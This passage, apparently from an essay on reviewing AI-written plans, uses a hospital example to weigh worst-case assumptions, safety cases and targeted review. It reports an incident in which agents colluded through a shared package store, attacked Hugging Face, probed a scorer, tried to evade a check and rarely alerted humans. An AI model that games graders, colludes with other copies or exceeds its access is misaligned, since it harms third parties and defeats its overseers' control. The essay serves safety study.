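| New kinds of job | 10% | 5.5% | 55% | 3% |
| All jobs | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.33% |

The averages are still 1% and 10%, but reviewers approve more than three times as many bad plans as you would expect from the averages alone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the two rates rise together. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, and perform significantly worse elsewhere. That finding concerns ability, and a weak plan isn't necessarily a bad one. But a grader can reward only what it can check, and a human reviewer will often have trouble checking the same things.

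High stakes can have a similar effect. The most dangerous jobs are usually rare, so staff have little practice reviewing them, and in an emergency everyone wants approval quickly. Recovering from a ransomware attack, for example, is unfamiliar, urgent and dangerous. The planner can read about the emergency too, which may change what it writes. High stakes also increase the damage from each bad plan that reviewers approve, which a count of those plans doesn't show.

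Reviewers can see whether a job is novel or high-stakes before they read the plan, so the hospital can review those jobs more deeply without assuming the planner is an enemy. This approach works for conditions that are visible in advance, but it doesn't address a planner whose copies work together.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

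Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents shared a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

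More than 90% of the agents joined the attack, out of 533 that were already active on the board when it began. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. Another took part but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's running machines. When an agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The investigators found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

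People who would keep the worst-case assumption can argue that the incident shows separate copies of a model can work together on a large scale without anyone designing them to, so a reviewer can't count on one copy to report another. Agents on the board often seemed to understand very terse messages at once. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks, which makes Shlegeris's assumption about coordinated copies easier to believe.

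It also matters for resampling, because the hospital's five drafts are separate pieces of evidence only if the runs that produced them have no shared place to write and coordinate. *OpenAI trained its models for months while those models were …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody could have caught such coordination by looking at a single model, because it appears only in the pattern of activity across many. A reviewer who reads one plan at a time would miss it for the same reason.

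People who would relax the assumption can point to what triggered the agents' failures. These usually began with an impossible task, and the example of other agents then led more to join in. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The failures seem to depend on context, and a careful overseer could have recognised both triggers.

The agents were also far from knowing exactly which safeguards they faced. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they then spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the episode a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended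 ways. The LessWrong post argues that the coordination began when a model left a useful note somewhere, and that this isn't scheming. But according to METR, the main board in July began with a deliberate request for help.

The incident therefore supports the worst-case assumption about coordination much better than the ones about constant hostility and full knowledge of the safeguards. It is debatable how reassuring that is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, in her personal view, the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had set out to fool human investigators.

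Neither side can infer a failure rate from these figures, because the 1,200 agents were the ones that found the board and used it, and nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found it. The investigators couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't test whether the behaviour disappeared when its tasks were solvable.

The investigation had other limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed the questions with the investigators and could redact the report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis agent failed to make clear that a plainly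 deceptive action was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying, but couldn't rule that out.

That last problem affects one of the checks that Shlegeris thought the worst-case assumption undervalued. A copy of a model may be too charitable when it checks another copy's work, even if the two aren't colluding. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than the help more capable models provide. He adds that the team didn't have a decent understanding of several central parts of the story until its final day.

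### Safety cases that argue from inability

Instead of arguing about what a planner wants, a developer can try to show that it is unable to do harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues sketched how to write one about scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

chance of harm from scheming = chance that the AI can scheme × chance that it will, if it can × chance that it causes harm, if it does

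An argument from inability is meant to show that the first or last factor is small. The hospital's record of sound plans is mainly evidence about the middle factor, whether the planner will misbehave. Balesni and colleagues thought arguments about that factor were too immature to make a safety case on their own, although they could support one.

At the time, the best publicly known agents could do tasks that took a person up to about 30 minutes, and developers argued that their models were safe mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. A developer could test whether a model could work out that its overseers' aims were opposed to its own and act on this. If the model failed such tests, and the testers had good reason to think it wasn't deliberately underperforming, its intentions hardly mattered. The developer also had to show that the tests covered every relevant ability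 and resembled real use. Balesni and colleagues expected this argument to become harder to make as models improved.

By 2026, the claim that a leading model can't scheme was no longer believable. The agents on the message board had spent days planning how to fool an automated overseer. Cotra expected frontier agents to be able, within about six months of August 2026, to keep a hidden, lasting operation running inside an AI company. The forecast did not imply that they would do so.

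A narrower argument may still work. Balesni and colleagues note that a claim that a model can't do harm can apply to one deployment, even if the model could do harm in another. Their example is a model with superhuman persuasive ability that people use only to sort items into categories, with no room to write out its reasoning. Similarly, the hospital could argue that a planner with read-only access can't wipe a server.

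The argument from inability has two gaps. First, as systems become more autonomous, they may gain access that nobody meant to give them, as Balesni and colleagues warned and as the agents did when they turned a package store into a message board. The second gap is specific to plan review. A planner without permission to wipe the servers could still write a plan that leads staff to wipe them. The argument therefore has to cover what people do with the plan as well as what the planner can do by itself.

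If the hospital keeps every old server for a week after a move, no plan can destroy the only good copy of the records on the day staff carry it out. Balesni and colleagues would probably call this a control measure, since people impose it, but like inability, it works whether the planner is careless, strategic or somewhere in between.

Such an argument needs revision when the planner changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for safety cases that developers can update as they modify and redeploy a system. If the hospital adopted a new model version or gave the planner a new tool, it would have reason to check again what the planner can access.

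### Assuming the worst only in some contexts

Another compromise is to keep worst-case review for high-stakes jobs and for contexts where the planner has no record. In the example where a tenth of jobs are new, if stricter review lowers the miss rate on those jobs from 55% to 10% and doesn't change it on the others, the share of all jobs that end in an approved bad plan falls from 0.33% to about 0.08%. Reviewing the other 90% of jobs takes no more work than before.

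This works to the extent that reviewers can recognize the dangerous contexts. The hospital is still at risk if the planner misbehaves in familiar work under a condition no one has discovered, or if it behaves well on new jobs because it expects close attention there and less on familiar ones.

To protect against those cases, the hospital could be pessimistic about where the planner fails without being pessimistic about how often. Wherever the failures fall, the share of approved bad plans can't exceed:

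average(r) × the highest miss rate in any context

If the planner fails on 1% of jobs and review never misses more than 20% of bad plans in any context, at most 0.2% of jobs end in an approved bad plan. If review missed every bad plan in one context, that limit would rise to 1%, because all the failures could occur there. On this view, an extra hour of review helps most in the context where review is weakest, even if the planner has never failed there.

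To apply the rule, the hospital has to know its miss rates, and few records would contain them because a missed fault usually leaves no trace. Staff could measure them by planting faults in plans and counting how many the reviewers find. Balesni and colleagues similarly recommend regular staged attacks, because human checkers become less vigilant after long periods without an incident. The planted faults need to appear under real conditions, such as late on a Friday before a fixed date. If reviewers found 18 out of 20, the miss rate could still be as high as about 28%, by the same 95% standard as before.

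Even then, the bound is more reliable for accidental gates than for strategic ones. A strategic planner can choose the kind of fault as well as the context, so its faults may be harder to catch than any that staff think to plant. It can also fail more often once it learns that nobody is catching it, and average(r) would then no longer be 1%.

For this reason, the hospital may want to apply the worst-case assumption to particular steps in every context, such as wiping a server, which is irreversible even in a routine job. Keeping the old servers for a week, or having staff run the trial restore themselves before any wipe, takes far less effort than ten hours of review on every plan and doesn't depend on where the planner's gates are. Staff could then review the rest of a routine plan as the work of a fallible planner.

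It is difficult to list the steps for which reviewers should assume the worst. Deleting data is an obvious one, but changing who can read patient records may also be impossible to undo once someone has copied them. Hospital staff should base the list on what their systems allow and write it without the planner's help, since a seriously flawed plan may describe its most dangerous step as routine.
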